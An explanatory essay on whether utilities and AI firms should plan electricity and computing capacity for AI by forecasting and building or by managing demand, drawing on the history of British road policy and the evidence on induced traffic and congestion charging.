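# Predict and Provide or Demand Management: Planning Power and Computing Capacity for AI

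## Two ways to plan for growing demand

A company that wants to open a data center, a building full of servers on which it or its customers train and run AI models, usually asks the local utility for electricity. The utility delivers power in the area and in many places also owns the power stations. The largest requests are for as much power as a city uses. The utility has to answer without knowing whether the customer will end up needing the power, since the developer may lose its financing or may have asked several other utilities to supply the same project. If the utility starts building right away, it may end up with a power station nobody needs. But power stations and high-voltage lines generally take longer to build than data centers do, so a utility that waits for certainty may have to turn customers away or run its grid with too little power in reserve.

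Planners have two broad ways to handle growing demand. Under *predict and provide*, they forecast demand, take it as given, and choose only how much capacity to build to meet it. Under *demand management*, they change how much customers use, or when or where they use it, through prices, conditions, limits or efficiency. A utility using predict and provide would add the data center to its forecast and order the turbines. A utility using demand management might offer the same customer an earlier connection if the customer agrees to cut its use on the few hottest afternoons of the year, or ask for a deposit large enough to deter developers who are only testing the market. Most plans mix the two, and demand management also needs a forecast, because planners can't decide how far to reduce a peak without some idea of how high it would otherwise be.

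The phrase "predict and provide" comes from British road policy. In the 1940s and 1950s British planners decided to provide enough road space for the traffic they forecast, and critics later gave the approach its name. Goodwin (2026), in *Impact of Induced Demand on Benefits*, a paper for Britain's Department for Transport, is unsure who coined the phrase but tentatively suggests Owens (1995), in *From 'predict and provide' to 'predict and prevent'?*. The quotation marks in that title may mean that the phrase was already in use. The argument is older than the phrase. Goodwin cites Sidney and Beatrice Webb, who in 1913 already called it an "old issue" whether to restrain the traffic to suit the road or build the road to suit the traffic.

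In 1989 the British government doubled its road program to £12 billion. Nine years later a new government abandoned the principle behind it in a White Paper (a formal statement of policy). *Beyond 'predict and provide'* (Goulden, Ryley and Dingwall, 2014) quotes the White Paper's conclusion that "'Predict and provide' didn't work". *Transformation of transport policy in Great Britain* (1999), an article on the White Paper, lists health, the environment and business efficiency among the reasons, along with the country's inability to add road space as fast as traffic was predicted to grow. There was also a worry that new roads brought new traffic. The replacement was transport demand management. Goulden and colleagues write that predict and provide followed the market, while demand management was supposed to shape it. But by 2000 ministers had a ten-year plan that leaned back toward roads,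 and Goulden and colleagues class the high-speed rail line from London to Birmingham as predict and provide. Owens had doubted in 1995 that either pricing or land-use planning would do enough alone.

### Quantities a power planner works with

Newspapers mostly report how much electricity data centers use in a year. Grid planners worry more about *peak demand*, the highest power drawn at one time, because it determines how much generating and grid capacity is needed. Yearly use is an amount of energy, measured for whole countries in terawatt-hours (TWh), or billions of kilowatt-hours, while peak demand is a rate of energy use, measured in gigawatts (GW). Drawing one gigawatt continuously for a year uses 8.76 TWh.

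The *load factor*, average power use divided by maximum power use, links the two. A hypothetical data center with a 100-megawatt connection (a tenth of a gigawatt) that averages 60 megawatts and peaks at 80 has a load factor of 60/80, or 75 percent. If a utility had built for the full 100, a fifth of that capacity would sit unused even at the customer's busiest moment. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, notes in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that operators of real data centers add servers gradually and often ask for a larger connection than they need at first, so the true peak stays uncertain for some time.

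Some capacity has to stand idle anyway. Power stations break down and the weather changes, so grids keep *spare capacity* above the peak they expect. Thousands of customers share that reserve, whereas a data center that supplies itself has to build its own. By the IEA's analysis, a site that relies on its own gas generators needs generating capacity 30 to 70 percent above its demand. Spare capacity also determines how a new customer affects everyone else's bills. If a system has plenty, a large, steady user spreads the cost of existing plants over more units of electricity, and prices can fall. If the system is tight, the same customer forces new investment, and prices can rise.

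Developers who want power join the *connection queue*, the list of projects that have asked to connect to the grid. The queue is a poor forecast of demand because it contains *speculative requests*, which duplicate a request made elsewhere or are for projects that developers may never build.

The last of these quantities is *elasticity*, the percentage change in use for a one percent change in price, travel time or capacity. If data centers used 0.2 percent less electricity for every one percent rise in its price, their price elasticity would be −0.2, and a utility that wanted them to use 10 percent less would have to raise the price by about half. Elasticity also affects how much use grows when capacity is added. Goodwin argues that the more elastic the demand for road travel, the more extra traffic a new road brings. So a planner can't consistently claim that data centers would barely respond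 to a higher power price and that a lower price would attract many more of them. AI companies may, however, care little about the price and a great deal about how long they wait for a connection. The relevant elasticity would then be the one for waiting time, and the comparison with roads would be closer than it first seems, since the main burden of driving is also time.

### What the computing is for

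*Compute* is the processing capacity, mostly specialized chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. Training creates a model by having many chips work together, often for weeks or months, to adjust its internal numbers until it performs well. Running the model means using it to answer each request. When planning capacity, a company can choose how large a training run to attempt and when to start it, and can in principle do it far from its users. The capacity needed to run a model depends on users' requests, which they want answered immediately.

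The energy needed to run AI models is the number of tasks people set multiplied by the energy each task takes. The number of tasks has been rising very fast, while the energy per task has been falling very fast. The IEA estimates that energy per task has recently fallen by a factor of ten or more each year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under one percent of what data centers use today. But generating video, reasoning at length, or working as an agent (carrying out a job of many steps without help) can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. Small errors in estimating either trend lead to very different totals after five years.

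Training and running AI models also creates a load that is hard for the grid to handle. The power drawn by the servers in an AI data center can change by more than half of their rated power within a second, which is why operators are installing batteries. Because these swings happen over seconds, a site can still have a high load factor over the year.

### Who decides

No single body plans for AI's electricity. Utilities forecast demand in their own areas and build the local network. Grid operators run the high-voltage system, balance supply and demand moment to moment, and in many places manage the connection queue. Regulators approve what a monopoly utility may spend and charge, so they have a large say in who pays for a mistake. Ministries set the rules that regulators apply and sometimes decide where data centers may be built. In some places one regulated company owns everything from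 the power station to the meter, while in others private generators compete to build power stations and no single body is responsible for ensuring there is enough capacity.

On the computing side, the planners are mostly AI companies and the cloud companies that rent out servers. They forecast how much compute they will need and order chips, buildings and power to match, which is predict and provide with private money. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the capital spending of five technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025 and is expected to rise another 75 percent in 2026. AI companies don't have a utility's general duty to serve whoever asks. When they run short of compute, they can quickly raise prices, limit how much each customer uses, or hold back a product, whereas a grid operator who runs short of power may have to cut people off. Chips also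 go out of date in a few years, while a transmission line can serve for decades. A utility may therefore still be collecting the cost of a line long after the company that asked for it has replaced its servers several times, or left.

### How much electricity data centers use

Data centers used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. That was about 1.7 percent of world consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts at 28,600 TWh. Data-center use rose 17 percent that year, compared with 3 percent for electricity use as a whole, and use at sites built mainly for AI rose 50 percent.

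In the spring of 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, around 3 percent of the world total. Its *World Energy Outlook*, published in November, projects roughly 1,000 TWh, which Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, describes as double the current level. Either figure implies growth of about 15 percent a year, a little slower than in 2025. In the spring the IEA also projected that electricity use at AI-focused sites would triple by 2030, growing about 25 percent a year, half the pace of 2025.

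These numbers depend on assumptions about government policy. The 1,000 TWh figure comes from the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Evans (2026), in *IEA*, explains that this scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but does not assume that governments will keep every pledge. If a country set a hard limit on data centers next year, it would depart from those assumptions.

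The projection also takes supply into account. The IEA's central figure for 2030 barely changed between its 2025 and spring 2026 reports, although investment was booming. The IEA attributes this to shortages of chips, memory and power equipment, and to long waits for grid connections. It adds that investment in clearing these bottlenecks could push use higher after 2030. The projection therefore estimates how much electricity data centers will probably use given what others manage to build for them, not how much they would use if supply were unconstrained.

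Local figures can be much more extreme. *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, a post from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, reports that 140 proposed British data centers could together need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand. Running at full capacity all year, they would use 438 TWh, nine-tenths of what all the world's data centers used in 2025. Demand on that scale is unlikely, but a planner still has to decide which of the 140 proposals to take seriously.

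### Growth that would come anyway

In 1994 SACTRA, a committee advising the British government on trunk roads, asked a question that applies almost unchanged to power lines: "does improving the road system introduce extra traffic", traffic that would not otherwise be there? *External growth* is growth that would occur whether or not the planner builds, such as the extra road traffic that comes from rising incomes and a growing population. *Induced demand* is use that occurs only because someone added capacity. On roads it is usually called *induced traffic*, a term Goodwin says SACTRA proposed in place of "generated traffic" because people were confusing the older term with a different one in traffic modeling.

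Suppose a region's external growth over ten years is 2 GW, and each new gigawatt of capacity attracts another half a gigawatt of data centers that would not otherwise have come. (The half is invented to keep the arithmetic easy.) A planner who ignores this induced demand builds 2 GW and finds 3 GW of new demand. Adding the missing gigawatt attracts another half, and so on, until capacity meets demand at 4 GW. In general, if *G* is external growth and *s* is the induced demand per unit of new capacity, capacity meets demand at *G*/(1 − *s*). If *s* reaches one, capacity never catches up.

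Ten years later, the same region has 4 GW of new plant, all of it busy, but only 2 GW of that demand would have come anyway. The plant would be just as busy if all the growth had been external, so a planner going by the record would conclude that demand grew by 4 GW, that the forecasts were if anything too low, and that the next plan should start from there. To separate induced growth from external growth, the planner has to compare the region with similar places that did not build, or find another way to estimate what would have happened there.

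Goodwin describes how road planners who leave out induced traffic overestimate both how bad traffic will be without a new road and how well it will flow with one, so they overstate the road's benefit. The equivalent for electricity would be a utility telling its regulator that 4 GW of customers will go unserved unless it builds new capacity, and that prices will ease once it does.

Planners can also make the opposite mistake. A planner who has read that new roads induce traffic may decide that data-center demand is mostly induced too, build nothing, and expect the customers to stay away. If the 2 GW of demand was external, the customers come anyway, and everyone on the grid faces a shortage or higher prices.

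Location complicates estimates of induced demand for electricity more than for roads. A data center that chooses a region for its available power might otherwise have been built in another state or country. Its demand is induced from the perspective of the region that built the power station, but globally it is external growth that has moved. A regional planner and the IEA can therefore classify the same building differently and both be right, so an estimate of induced demand means little unless the reader knows what area it covers.

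Calling demand induced also doesn't settle whether to build for it. Goodwin stresses that drivers make extra trips on a new road because the trips are worth something to them. People also benefit from using a data center that exists only because a region had power to spare. Extra traffic harms other people through congestion and pollution. The equivalent harms on a grid are higher bills and thinner reserves, but these effects may be small if there is enough spare capacity. In the example, the first 2 GW are for customers who will ask for power in any case, and the region can choose to serve the other 2 GW if it thinks doing so is worthwhile.

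## How new roads generate traffic, and what road charges do to it

Road researchers have been trying to separate induced traffic from external growth for about a century. When the Great West Road opened in London in 1925, it immediately carried four and a half times as many vehicles as the old route, according to a 1938 survey for the Ministry of Transport. Traffic on the old route did not fall, and over the following years traffic grew on both roads. Goodwin, who quotes the survey, knows of no earlier official example of new roads creating traffic. But more people were buying cars in those years anyway, so some of the growth was probably external.

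### From a shorter trip to a busier road

A car trip takes money and, above all, time. When a wider road cuts the time, people drive more. Some make trips they had been avoiding. Others drive to a larger shop farther away, or stop taking the train. Over several years, developers build houses, offices and shopping centers near the faster road, and the people who live and work there add more trips. Firms also change how they operate. After the Humber Bridge opened in England, companies told researchers that they were serving a larger area and had changed the number or size of their depots, according to a 1986 study that Goodwin cites.

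Goodwin (1996), in *Empirical evidence on induced traffic*, concluded that an average road improvement had brought 10 percent more traffic in the short term and 20 percent in the long term, and that double those amounts might not be very unusual, especially at peak hours. For the elasticity of traffic with respect to travel time, he proposed an average of −0.5 soon after a road improves and as much as −1.0 once people have had years to adjust. At those values, a widening that cut a trip by 20 percent, from 40 minutes to 32, would raise traffic by about 10 percent in the short term and up to about 20 percent in the long term. The long-term response is larger because people take years to change where they live and work.

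The extra cars also slow the road down, so drivers don't keep the whole 8 minutes. Suppose 1,000 cars an hour used the road before the widening, and every 10 cars added afterward lengthen everyone's trip by 0.4 minutes (both numbers are invented). With an elasticity of −0.5, traffic settles at about 1,067 cars an hour and the trip takes a little under 35 minutes. With an elasticity of −1.0, it settles at 1,100 cars and 36 minutes, so half the time saving is lost. Traffic would grow by the full 20 percent only if the trip still took 32 minutes with all the extra cars on the road.

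How much traffic an extra lane attracts therefore depends on how congested the road already was. It attracts a lot of cars to a jammed urban bridge, where it saves a lot of time at first, but none to a quiet rural road, where it saves no time.

### New traffic and rerouted traffic

Counting cars on a widened road doesn't show which trips are new and which used to take another route. In 1962 the economist Anthony Downs described how travellers converge on a faster road from other routes, hours and kinds of transport. Cervero (2001), a planning professor at Berkeley, points out in the review *Induced Demand* that only those who used to take a train or bus add to the total number of car trips. Drivers who just change route or hour still use up part of the time saving, and they may relieve the roads they left.

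Estimates of how much traffic a new road brings depend on whether researchers count rerouted trips. VTPI, a transport research institute in Canada, uses the older term "generated traffic" for all the additional peak traffic on a particular road, and "induced vehicle travel" for the increase in total driving. The two can differ greatly. When Amsterdam completed its ring road and removed a major bottleneck at a tunnel, researchers found that many drivers had switched from other routes and off-peak hours, but that there was little new travel in the short run.

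Studying a single road can also understate the effect, because drivers on new trips use other roads to reach the widened one. In 1993 work on California, summarized by Cervero, Hansen and colleagues estimated the elasticity of traffic with respect to lane length at 0.15 to 0.30 over four years on individual stretches of highway. The short-term figure was 0.32 to 0.50 for counties and 0.54 to 0.61 for metropolitan areas. A study of a metropolitan area includes the feeder roads, and most rerouted trips cancel out because they begin and end inside the area.

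### Measuring the extra traffic

SACTRA, the committee that asked the British government's road planners about extra traffic, used many kinds of evidence in its 1994 report because each had weaknesses. The evidence included traffic counts before and after roads opened, surveys of drivers, and studies of how people respond to fuel prices. Fuel prices are useful because they change often and for reasons unrelated to roads. If drivers value the time a trip takes at three times what they spend on fuel, a one percent cut in travel time should affect driving about three times as much as a one percent cut in the fuel price. Researchers can therefore use fuel price studies to estimate how drivers will respond to a faster road before it is built.

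SACTRA also compared traffic forecasts with traffic counts. British planners in the 1980s normally left induced traffic out of their forecasts for individual roads, so any traffic above the forecast might be induced. According to Cervero, SACTRA found that forecasts were on average 10 to 20 percent below actual traffic. The Department of Transport replied that its forecasts of general growth had been too low, which would produce the same gap without any induced traffic. SACTRA doubted the size of the department's correction for this, but the data weren't good enough to settle the argument.

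Forecasts that are too high cause the opposite error and hide induced traffic. Suppose planners expect general growth to take a road from 100 cars to 120, but it takes the road only to 105 and the new lane induces 15 more. The count then matches the forecast of 120, so the comparison shows no induced traffic. From about 2002, National Highways, which runs England's main roads, judged its completed projects by comparing counts with forecasts, at a time when national forecasts were too high. It reported that most projects showed no sign of induced traffic.

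In 2017 Sloman, Hopkinson and Taylor compared a sample of the same agency's improved roads with similar unimproved roads in the same region. They found about as much induced traffic as SACTRA had, or more. National Highways adopted this method in its 2024 manual. Goodwin found at least one evaluation that uses it, for a stretch of the M1 motorway, but its data end in 2022, when the pandemic was still distorting traffic. He recommends that the agency recalculate all its past evaluations.

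The most influential estimate for whole cities comes from Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*. They studied 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003 and estimated an equation of the form

ln *Q* = *a* + *ρ* ln *R* + (other characteristics of the city) + error,

where *Q* is the distance that vehicles travel on the city's interstate highways, *R* is the total length of interstate lanes, and *ρ* is the elasticity between them. They found *ρ* close to one. A city with 10 percent more interstate lanes gets 10 percent more interstate traffic, so each lane carries as many cars as before and congestion does not ease. Downs had suggested a law of this kind for expressways in 1962.

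The extra traffic came from residents who drove more, from more commercial driving, and from people moving to cities with more roads. Little of it was diverted from other roads in the same city. Duranton and Turner also found that public transport had no measurable effect on the total distance driven, and that other major urban roads probably increase traffic slightly less than proportionally, though they could not apply their best method to those roads.

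Estimates for whole road networks are much lower. The British government commissioned WSP and RAND Europe to update SACTRA's evidence in 2018. RAND's *A review of induced travel demand* reports that studies of American states and of the Dutch national network point to an elasticity of about 0.2, so 10 percent more road would bring 2 percent more traffic. This is consistent with an elasticity of one for interstates. Interstates make up about 1.5 percent of road length in American urban areas and carry 24 percent of the traffic, so adding a tenth to them adds a small amount of road where drivers want it most. An average over all roads includes many with no congestion to relieve.

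The size of the effect on English trunk roads is still uncertain. Most of the evidence that RAND reviewed concerns large metropolitan areas outside Britain, and there is very little evidence on where induced traffic comes from. Newer estimates still vary. Shahzad and Naveed's 2025 study of a division of Pakistan, which Goodwin praises, put the elasticity of traffic to lane length at 0.6. Caltrans' *Updated Estimates of Induced Travel Demand from Roadway Expansions* (2026) describes a project, due for completion on November 30, 2026, to adjust California's estimates for different kinds of places and road projects.

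### Roads that follow traffic

Governments build roads where they expect traffic to grow, so cities with more roads would have more traffic even if roads induced none. In Chicago, researchers found that substantial population growth near two expressways preceded their construction by more than a decade. Cervero argued in the magazine ACCESS in 2003 that most studies of induced traffic had handled this problem poorly, and that the close match between roads and traffic could simply mean planners were doing their job.

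He and Hansen tested the idea on 34 California counties over about twenty years, estimating together how roads affect traffic and how traffic affects road building. They found that 10 percent more lane length brought 6 percent more traffic, and that 10 percent more traffic brought 3 percent more lane length. The objection that roads follow traffic was therefore correct, but a large induced effect remained after they allowed for it. An earlier study by Hansen, which estimated only the effect of roads on traffic, had found that 10 percent more lane length brought 9 percent more traffic within four years.

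Duranton and Turner handled the problem with *instruments*, facts that influenced where roads went but should have no other connection with how much people drive now. They used the routes of exploration expeditions between 1835 and 1850, the rail network of 1898, and a preliminary plan for the interstate system. The explorers, for example, can't have chosen their routes in response to traffic in 1993. If cities on these routes have more interstate lanes today and also more driving, the lanes are the likely reason. But an old railway may also have shaped a city in other ways, for instance by attracting factories. Duranton and Turner therefore also compared cities with one another and followed the same cities over time, and they reasoned that all these methods were unlikely to be wrong by the same amount.

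Cervero still thought the county figures left something out, since drivers respond to speed rather than to road capacity itself. In *Road Expansion, Urban Growth, and Induced Travel* (2001), he studied 24 California freeway expansions from 1980 to 1994. He estimated how new lanes changed speeds, how lanes and speeds changed the amount of building within two miles of the road, how speeds and buildings changed traffic, and how traffic influenced the next decision to widen. A doubling of capacity was associated with an 80 percent rise in traffic. He attributed a 40 percent rise to the capacity itself, because only about half of the gains in speed and building came from the added lanes, and the rest came from growth in jobs and incomes.

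That is the best evidence for a smaller effect, but it has limits too. The projects were all in suburbs with small or medium-sized towns. Cervero had traffic counts only for the freeways, so his 40 percent includes drivers who had switched from other roads and leaves out new traffic on the roads leading to the freeways. He also had to assume that building was spread evenly across each town. His estimate differs from the one-for-one result partly because it measures the effect on a single suburban freeway, while the one-for-one result covers all the interstates in a metropolitan area.

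Some studies find no induced traffic. Matched-pair studies compare an improved road with a similar unimproved one. In Melbourne, traffic on a corridor with a new freeway link grew by 1.7 percent a year after researchers subtracted drivers who had changed route or hour, while traffic on two comparison routes grew by 2.7 percent. A comparison of 18 stretches of California highway between 1976 and 1996 found practically the same growth on improved and unimproved roads. But in the 20 British pairs in Goodwin's 1996 review, induced traffic accounted for an average of 25 percent of traffic growth, ranging from 7 to 66 percent. Its average share rose from 10 percent within a year to 33 percent over five years.

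Matched-pair comparisons depend on how similar the two roads were. If planners widened a road because they expected its surroundings to grow, the comparison exaggerates the induced traffic. If they chose it for some other reason, such as safety, the error could go the other way. A study of one stretch of road also misses new traffic on the roads around it, which may explain why results for single roads vary so much while most regional studies find an effect. The researchers cautioned that their study of 18 California stretches might have understated induced traffic because they couldn't choose truly comparable roads.

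Removing road space also tests how traffic responds to capacity. In 1998 Cairns, Hass-Klau and Goodwin collected around a hundred cases in which cities closed streets to cars, gave lanes to buses, or lost roads to repairs and disasters. Some traffic disappeared. The amount varied widely but was of roughly the same order as the increases after road building. In five London neighborhoods that restricted through traffic between 2021 and 2023, journeys on the surrounding roads took longer in the first year but had largely returned to their earlier times by the second and third, apparently because drivers needed time to adjust, as they do when roads are added.

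New roads can fill up with traffic even when most of the growth in driving would have happened without them. In the average metropolitan area Duranton and Turner studied, interstate lanes grew by about 12 percent between 1983 and 2003, while interstate traffic grew by 105 percent. Even at an elasticity as high as one, the new lanes alone would have raised traffic by only about 12 percent. Rising population, incomes and car ownership must account for most of the rest. Cervero cites a similar calculation by Heanue, who attributed 6 to 22 percent of Milwaukee's traffic growth from 1963 to 1991 to faster roads.

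### What the extra drivers gain and what they cost

Economists use the *rule of a half* to value what people gain from extra trips on a new road. In the example above, the trip falls from 40 minutes to 36 once traffic has adjusted. Someone who would have driven if the trip took 39 minutes, but no longer, gains 3 minutes, while someone who drives only because it now takes 36 gains almost nothing. If the longest trips that new drivers would accept are spread evenly between 36 and 40 minutes, they gain 2 minutes on average, half of the time saved. The rule is exact when the demand curve is a straight line and approximately right for small changes. It goes back to Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who used the same reasoning in 1844 to work out when a toll makes a road less useful to the public.

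The 1,000 drivers who used the road before each gain the full 4 minutes, but they would have gained 8 if no new drivers had come. The table below adds up the gains for one hour of traffic.

| Case | Cars per hour | Minutes per trip | Total gain, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the widening | 1,000 | 40 | – |
| Widened, no induced traffic | 1,000 | 32 | 8,000 |
| Widened, short term (elasticity −0.5) | 1,067 | 34.7 | about 5,500 |
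| Widened, long term (elasticity −1.0) | 1,100 | 36 | 4,200 |

In the long term, the 100 new drivers gain a total of 200 minutes but delay the original drivers by a total of 4,000. A planner who left out the new drivers would value the project at almost twice what it is worth. SACTRA reported that the delay to other drivers was usually much greater than the benefit to the new ones, which is why induced traffic normally reduces the value of a road. It would not have this effect on a road with spare capacity, where one more car delays nobody. Goodwin adds that appraisals should count pollution and other harms. New roads may also help the wider economy, but he regards those benefits as more elusive and harder to measure than congestion.

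Errors in estimating a road's benefits have an even greater effect on the decision to build. Suppose a road costs £100 million and would bring benefits worth £150 million, a net gain of £50 million. If induced traffic cuts the benefits by 20 percent, to £120 million, the net gain falls by 60 percent, to £20 million. SACTRA tested the effect of induced traffic by running models of British and other European cities with fixed traffic and again with traffic that could respond. It found that in congested urban areas even small changes in traffic made large differences to the economic benefit.

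Goodwin notes that public transport planners mostly welcome induced demand, since new passengers on a half-empty bus barely inconvenience the others and may have left a car at home. They worry about it only when trains or buses are already crowded.

### Charging for the delay

In the example, a driver deciding whether to use the widened road considers the 36 minutes the trip would take, but not the delay to others. One more car adds 0.04 minutes to the trip of each of the other 1,100 drivers, or 44 minutes in total. If the road authority charged for this delay, the people who valued the trip least would travel at another time, take another route or stay at home. With fewer cars on the road, each would cause less delay, so the right charge would be lower than the value of 44 minutes. A charge would also reduce the need to build, because it would remove some of the traffic.

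For the Eddington study, a 2006 review of transport and the economy, officials at Britain's Department for Transport modeled a national system in which every driver paid a price that covered the full cost of the trip to society, including congestion. Prices were therefore highest on the busiest roads. Goodwin reports that Britain would then have needed up to 80 percent less new road capacity from 2015 than under existing prices. In the model, total traffic fell by only 7 percent, but congestion fell by 52 percent. Most of the improvement came from drivers using emptier roads, traveling at quieter times, switching to other transport or choosing different destinations. Relatively little came from people giving up trips.

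These numbers come from a model, and Britain has not introduced national road pricing. The model also assumed that drivers would notice and respond to prices that differed by place and time. But its results follow from the well-established fact that delay rises steeply as a road fills up. Moving a small share of cars away from the busiest places can therefore remove a large share of the delay.

Without road charges, planners still have to decide how much to build. Goodwin applies the *theory of the second best*, set out in 1956 by the economists Lipsey and Lancaster, who showed that when one market failure can't be corrected, removing another may make things worse. If a government won't charge for congestion, the amount of road that looks worthwhile at a price of zero isn't necessarily the right amount, because free roads attract trips that are worth less than the delay they cause. Cervero,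 by contrast, blamed congestion and pollution on mispriced roads and poor land-use planning. Writing in ACCESS, he argued that campaigners should fight for better prices instead of opposing every road regardless of its costs and benefits.

Planners can also combine building with restraint. After 1998 the British government commissioned regional studies that paired road improvements with measures to limit traffic, so that new traffic wouldn't use up the benefits. Goodwin writes that the forecasts of traffic growth, which later proved too high, made it seem that no restraint voters would accept could be enough. Overestimating external growth can therefore lead a government to give up on demand management.

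London, Stockholm and New York have charged drivers for entering the center. Their schemes are much cruder than the one in the Eddington model, because drivers pay to cross a boundary or to be inside it, however much delay they cause. London began with a £5 daily charge in February 2003. Transport for London reported that about 18 percent fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year and that congestion fell by around 30 percent. By about 2007 congestion had returned to roughly its earlier level, although fewer vehicles were still entering than before the charge. Transport for London attributed this mainly to reduced street capacity, caused by roadworks and by space given to buses and pedestrians.

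Stockholm came closer to a controlled experiment. The city charged drivers for seven months in 2006, stopped, and began charging again in August 2007. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth during the trial, mostly returned when the charge ended, and fell by a similar amount when the charge came back. External growth can't explain why traffic fell, rose and fell again when the charge changed. This is unusually good evidence that demand for peak-hour road space responds to price, including among people who had said they had no choice but to drive.

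In January 2025, New York began charging most cars $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street in the daytime. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the scheme and spends the revenue on public transport, reported about a tenth fewer vehicles in the first year. One year is too short to capture changes in where people live and work. If those changes follow a charge much as they follow a new road, the effect should grow over time. But some drivers who can afford the fee also return when streets get faster, and the charge would have to rise with incomes and with growth in demand from other causes to hold traffic down.

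## Why road planners left induced traffic out of their forecasts

British officials measured induced traffic and put it in their manuals, then left it out of almost every road appraisal for about fifteen years. Goodwin gives the fullest account of how this happened. He isn't a neutral witness, because he sat on SACTRA, the committee whose 1994 report ended the practice, but court and parliamentary records support key parts of his account.

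### A finding that planners kept forgetting

*Induced traffic again. And again. And again* (Goodwin, 2006) describes how planners soon forgot the lesson of the Great West Road and researchers rediscovered it, at the government's Road Research Laboratory in 1958 and at Oxford in 1963. In 1968 the Ministry of Transport included it in a manual on forecasting traffic for rural roads. The ministry told its engineers that generated traffic on large projects had often put totals 5 to 25 percent above the normal forecast. By 1971 a leading textbook explained how to allow for generated traffic in forecasts and appraisals, and this was not controversial.

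Sometime in the late 1970s the ministry decided that extra road capacity made no real difference to traffic levels, except in a few special cases such as new estuary crossings. The decision was connected with COBA, the ministry's new system of cost-benefit appraisal, although COBA itself allowed for the possibility of extra traffic. Goodwin has not found out exactly when officials decided this or what reasons they gave, and he knows of no published analysis that justifies it. He reports two suggested motives, which are that the assumption simplified modeling and that it made a more persuasive case for roads officials thought essential.

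### Putting the forecasts out of reach

When people objected to a proposed motorway, the government normally had to hold a public inquiry, at which an inspector heard the objections and advised the minister. One such inquiry, into two stretches of motorway near Birmingham, sat for a hundred days in 1973 and 1974. The objectors wanted to show that the government's forecasts, which came from the 1968 manual, were unreliable. The manual's method assumed that traffic would grow at the same rate nearly everywhere, along an S-shaped curve that flattened as car ownership neared its limit. Officials admitted that a forecast for a single road could be wrong by as much as 10 to 20 percent.

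The inspector let the objectors criticize the method and call their own experts, but did not let them cross-examine the department's experts. In 1975, after the inquiry ended, the department replaced the method with one that predicted slower growth. The minister approved both roads the next year without reopening the inquiry.

The Court of Appeal sided with the objectors. According to Commercial Motor's *Courting confusion*, Lord Denning, one of the judges, spoke of a "deplorable loss of confidence in public inquiries". The government then won its appeal to the House of Lords, at that time Britain's highest court, in *Bushell v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1980). Lord Diplock reasoned that the department needed a single yardstick to rank roads across the country, and that an inspector who heard only the evidence at one local inquiry was in no position to change it. He also reasoned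 that road building could not stop every time somebody improved the forecasting method. He treated the method as part of government policy, to be debated nationally. Lord Edmund-Davies dissented, according to a case note on *Bushell*.

Three weeks later Lord Avebury asked the government to change the law. According to Hansard (1980), the record of debates in Parliament, he told the House that six official forecasts made between 1960 and 1974 had all been "wildly over-stated", and asked where anyone could challenge such methods if not at an inquiry. The government's spokesman, Lord Mowbray and Stourton, replied that Parliament was the obvious place, that forecasters learned from their mistakes, and that a standing committee on trunk roads, SACTRA, was continually examining these matters. That June the junior minister Kenneth Clarke confirmed, in Hansard (1980), that objectors could still dispute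 how national policy applied to a particular road. SACTRA did not report on induced traffic until 1994.

The Bushell objectors were arguing about external growth, not induced traffic, but Lord Diplock's description of how the department decided whether a motorway was needed also shows how easily planners could overlook induced traffic. Officials estimated how much traffic the existing roads could bear, and how much would be using them fifteen years later without the motorway. If the roads would be unduly congested, officials concluded that the motorway was needed. The calculation did not include traffic that the motorway would create.

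### The 1989 program and SACTRA

During the 1980s, evidence grew against the assumption that new roads induce no traffic. Researchers at the Greater London Council found that traffic increased markedly whenever a road was built or substantially altered, both on the road itself and in the surrounding area, according to Travelwest's *Induced motor traffic* (2020). The government still made that assumption in 1989, when it published traffic forecasts much higher than any it had made before, along with a road program to match. When a journal reprinted the Greater London Council study in 1999, its editors complained that most British politicians still thought the effect didn't exist or was too small to worry about.

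The road program was in trouble well before SACTRA's report. Wolmar's newspaper article *Roads lobby receives fresh blow* (1994) describes widespread opposition to projects such as the motorway through Twyford Down in Hampshire. The Treasury had begun to suspect that the criteria for choosing roads were arbitrary, and had asked senior officials to telephone environmental campaigners for ideas on how to rein in the program. The Budget of November 1994 cut £200 million from the program's budget for each of the next two years. ArchiveWiki's *Trunk Roads in England 1994 Review* lists several motorways that the government had already canceled.

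Ministers received SACTRA's report in May 1994 and published it seven months later with a formal response (Hansard, 1994). In a written answer, the transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, accepted that new roads might sometimes raise traffic by more than the department usually allowed (Hansard, 1994). He promised to check every national road still in planning and to order new modeling wherever the extra traffic might weaken the economic case. He also called some of the committee's work inconclusive and saw no reason to delay any road or inquiry.

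Wolmar called the response "essentially prevarication". That seems harsh, since the department issued interim guidance on induced traffic at the same time and told local authorities in May 1995 to take account of SACTRA's recommendations. But planners had appraised many roads under the old rules. *R v Secretary of State for the Environment, ex parte Nicolson*, reported in Estates Gazette, concerned one of them, a ring road in the west of England. The inspector was writing his report when SACTRA's findings came out, and two months later he recommended the road based on an appraisal that assumed fixed demand. The objectors went to court.

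### How far the 1998 change lasted

After the 1998 White Paper rejected predict and provide, officials put 68 planned trunk-road projects through a new appraisal process and withdrew or deferred 37 of them. Noland and Lem (2000), in *Induced Travel*, credit SACTRA with a major part in the change of policy. Its influence on the individual decisions is less clear. Nellthorp and Mackie, whose analysis Noland and Lem cite, found that several environmental factors influenced which projects survived, but the cost-benefit result, where induced traffic would have counted, had no significant effect.

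Two years later the government's ten-year plan gave roads more than 45 percent of about £121 billion in public spending on transport. Ministers wanted to widen 5 percent of the trunk-road network, build 30 bypasses and carry out 80 major projects to reduce congestion. Noland and Lem observe that the government conceded in the plan that new capacity would not solve congestion, yet still relied partly on new capacity to reduce it.

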